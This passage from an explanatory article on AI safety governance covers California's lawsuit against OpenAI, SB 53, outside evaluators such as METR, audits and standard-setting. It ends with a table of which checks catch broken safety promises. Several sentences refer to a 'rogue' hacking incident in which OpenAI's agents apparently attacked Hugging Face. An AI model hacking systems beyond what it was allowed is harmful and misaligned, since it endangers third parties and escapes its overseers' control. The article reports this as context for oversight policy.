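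The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and its business, so one violation for each of 80 incidents would come to $400,000, less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. The total would be far larger if the court counted a violation for each person OpenAI misled.

The other remedies Bonta seeks may matter more. He wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) and to order better monitoring and secure testing environments (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). SB 53 provides only fines for breaking a framework, which may be one reason he turned to other laws.

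OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with its models' misbehaviour and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the claims.

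Pusateri's point about other laboratories could help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, if the company can show that its precautions were no worse than theirs. It wouldn't help against the claim that OpenAI misled people, which depends on what the company said and what it was doing at the time. OpenAI may also have made its defence harder by calling the attack evidence of what agents can do "without proper safeguards", in a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

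If the court orders OpenAI to hand over internal messages from before July, the messages may show whether staff knew the public assurances were wrong or believed them because nobody had checked.

Consumer law also avoids part of the problem with vague frameworks, because it covers misleading statements that a company makes elsewhere, such as in a blog post or an interview. The Florida Attorney General had already accused OpenAI in June of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. However, companies can protect themselves by saying less about safety.

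### What outside evaluators can see

Neither state law requires a company to let in outside evaluators. METR has examined Anthropic and OpenAI only by invitation, and both companies redacted some of its findings.

METR is a nonprofit funded by donations. As of 2025 it said it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they had given it free access to models. This removes one common conflict of interest, in which assessors soften their findings to keep a client. METR still needs the companies' permission to evaluate them again, so it could lose access after a harsh report. Its blunt review of Anthropic's August Risk Report suggests that this risk hasn't softened its findings so far.

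The companies' control over redactions is a bigger weakness. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, heavy redaction can trigger an outside review, but Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic decides whether a report is redacted heavily enough to trigger one. SB 53 also lets companies redact documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

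Anthropic has argued that wider outside review isn't feasible yet because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them by committing to work with them.

### Audits and who writes the standards

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, is one organisation trying to make such reviews routine. The main argument for audits is that an auditor can examine evidence that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish, then tell the public whether it supports the company's conclusion. METR has already done this at Anthropic. Under an audit regime, it would happen regularly, and the company couldn't choose which questions to leave out.

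Gallagher argues that audits achieve little if companies write the standards, and contrasts this with finance. In the United States, a nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules that auditors apply, and a federal regulator oversees the board.

The history of financial auditing also shows that auditors need supervision. Listed companies pay their own auditors, and Arthur Andersen approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron, which paid the firm for consulting as well as auditing. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to oversee auditors.

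An accountant can usually compare reported sales with bank records, but an auditor at Larch has no equivalent record to show whether the quiz detects dangerous models. Until researchers develop better tests, AI audits will be much better at showing whether a company followed its procedures than whether the procedures work.

The AI industry has been discussing a standards body since July 2026. If the companies control it, they will still write the rules for their own audits, but jointly. Gallagher prefers a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose own draft bill left out such licences.

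Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, sees SB 53's lack of detailed standards as arguably a strength, according to Gallagher. He argues that AI changes too quickly for policymakers to identify the best standards, so technologists should lead. The companies' experience supports his argument, since a 2025 law requiring Anthropic's tests of autonomous work or xAI's honesty test as they then stood would already be out of date.

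But the law could regulate how companies test without choosing the tests. It could require companies to decide in advance how many times they will run a test, publish results under both the old and new grading when they change it, and settle disputed wording before a release. These rules would have exposed or prevented much of the trouble at xAI and OpenAI, and they would not go out of date when a better test appeared.

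### Which failures each check would catch

The checks differ in which of the six outcomes for a promise they can detect.

| Check | Would catch | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fines under SB 53 or the RAISE Act | Broken promises in the legal framework, and narrow readings that a court rejects | Rewritten promises, and promises met in form only |
| EU Code, with fines under the AI Act | The same, and some promises met in form only, through outside assessment | Rewritten promises that still satisfy the Act |
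| Whistleblower protection | Broken or unfunded promises, if staff see a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law | Promises that staff wrongly believe the company is keeping |
| Suits over misleading statements | Broken or unfunded promises that the company said it was keeping | Promises that the company openly rewrites |
| Evaluators whom the company invites | Any failure that the company lets them see and report | Failures in whatever it withholds |
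| Audits against the company's own framework | Broken and unfunded promises, and narrow readings | Rewritten promises, and weak ones |
| Audits against outside standards | The same, and rewritten promises that fall below the standard | Promises met in form only, if the standard itself is poor |

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. An auditor could have checked how much of that the team received by comparing the total secured with what the team used. It is harder to deal with a company that rewrites its promises, because only a minimum standard set from outside limits how far the company can weaken them, and California law doesn't set one.

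Outside checks can also confirm that a company made a sacrifice to keep a promise. Evaluators inside Anthropic could find out, for example, whether it really stopped pretraining for six weeks. Without that confirmation, outsiders can hardly tell a company that makes a sacrifice from one that only announces it.
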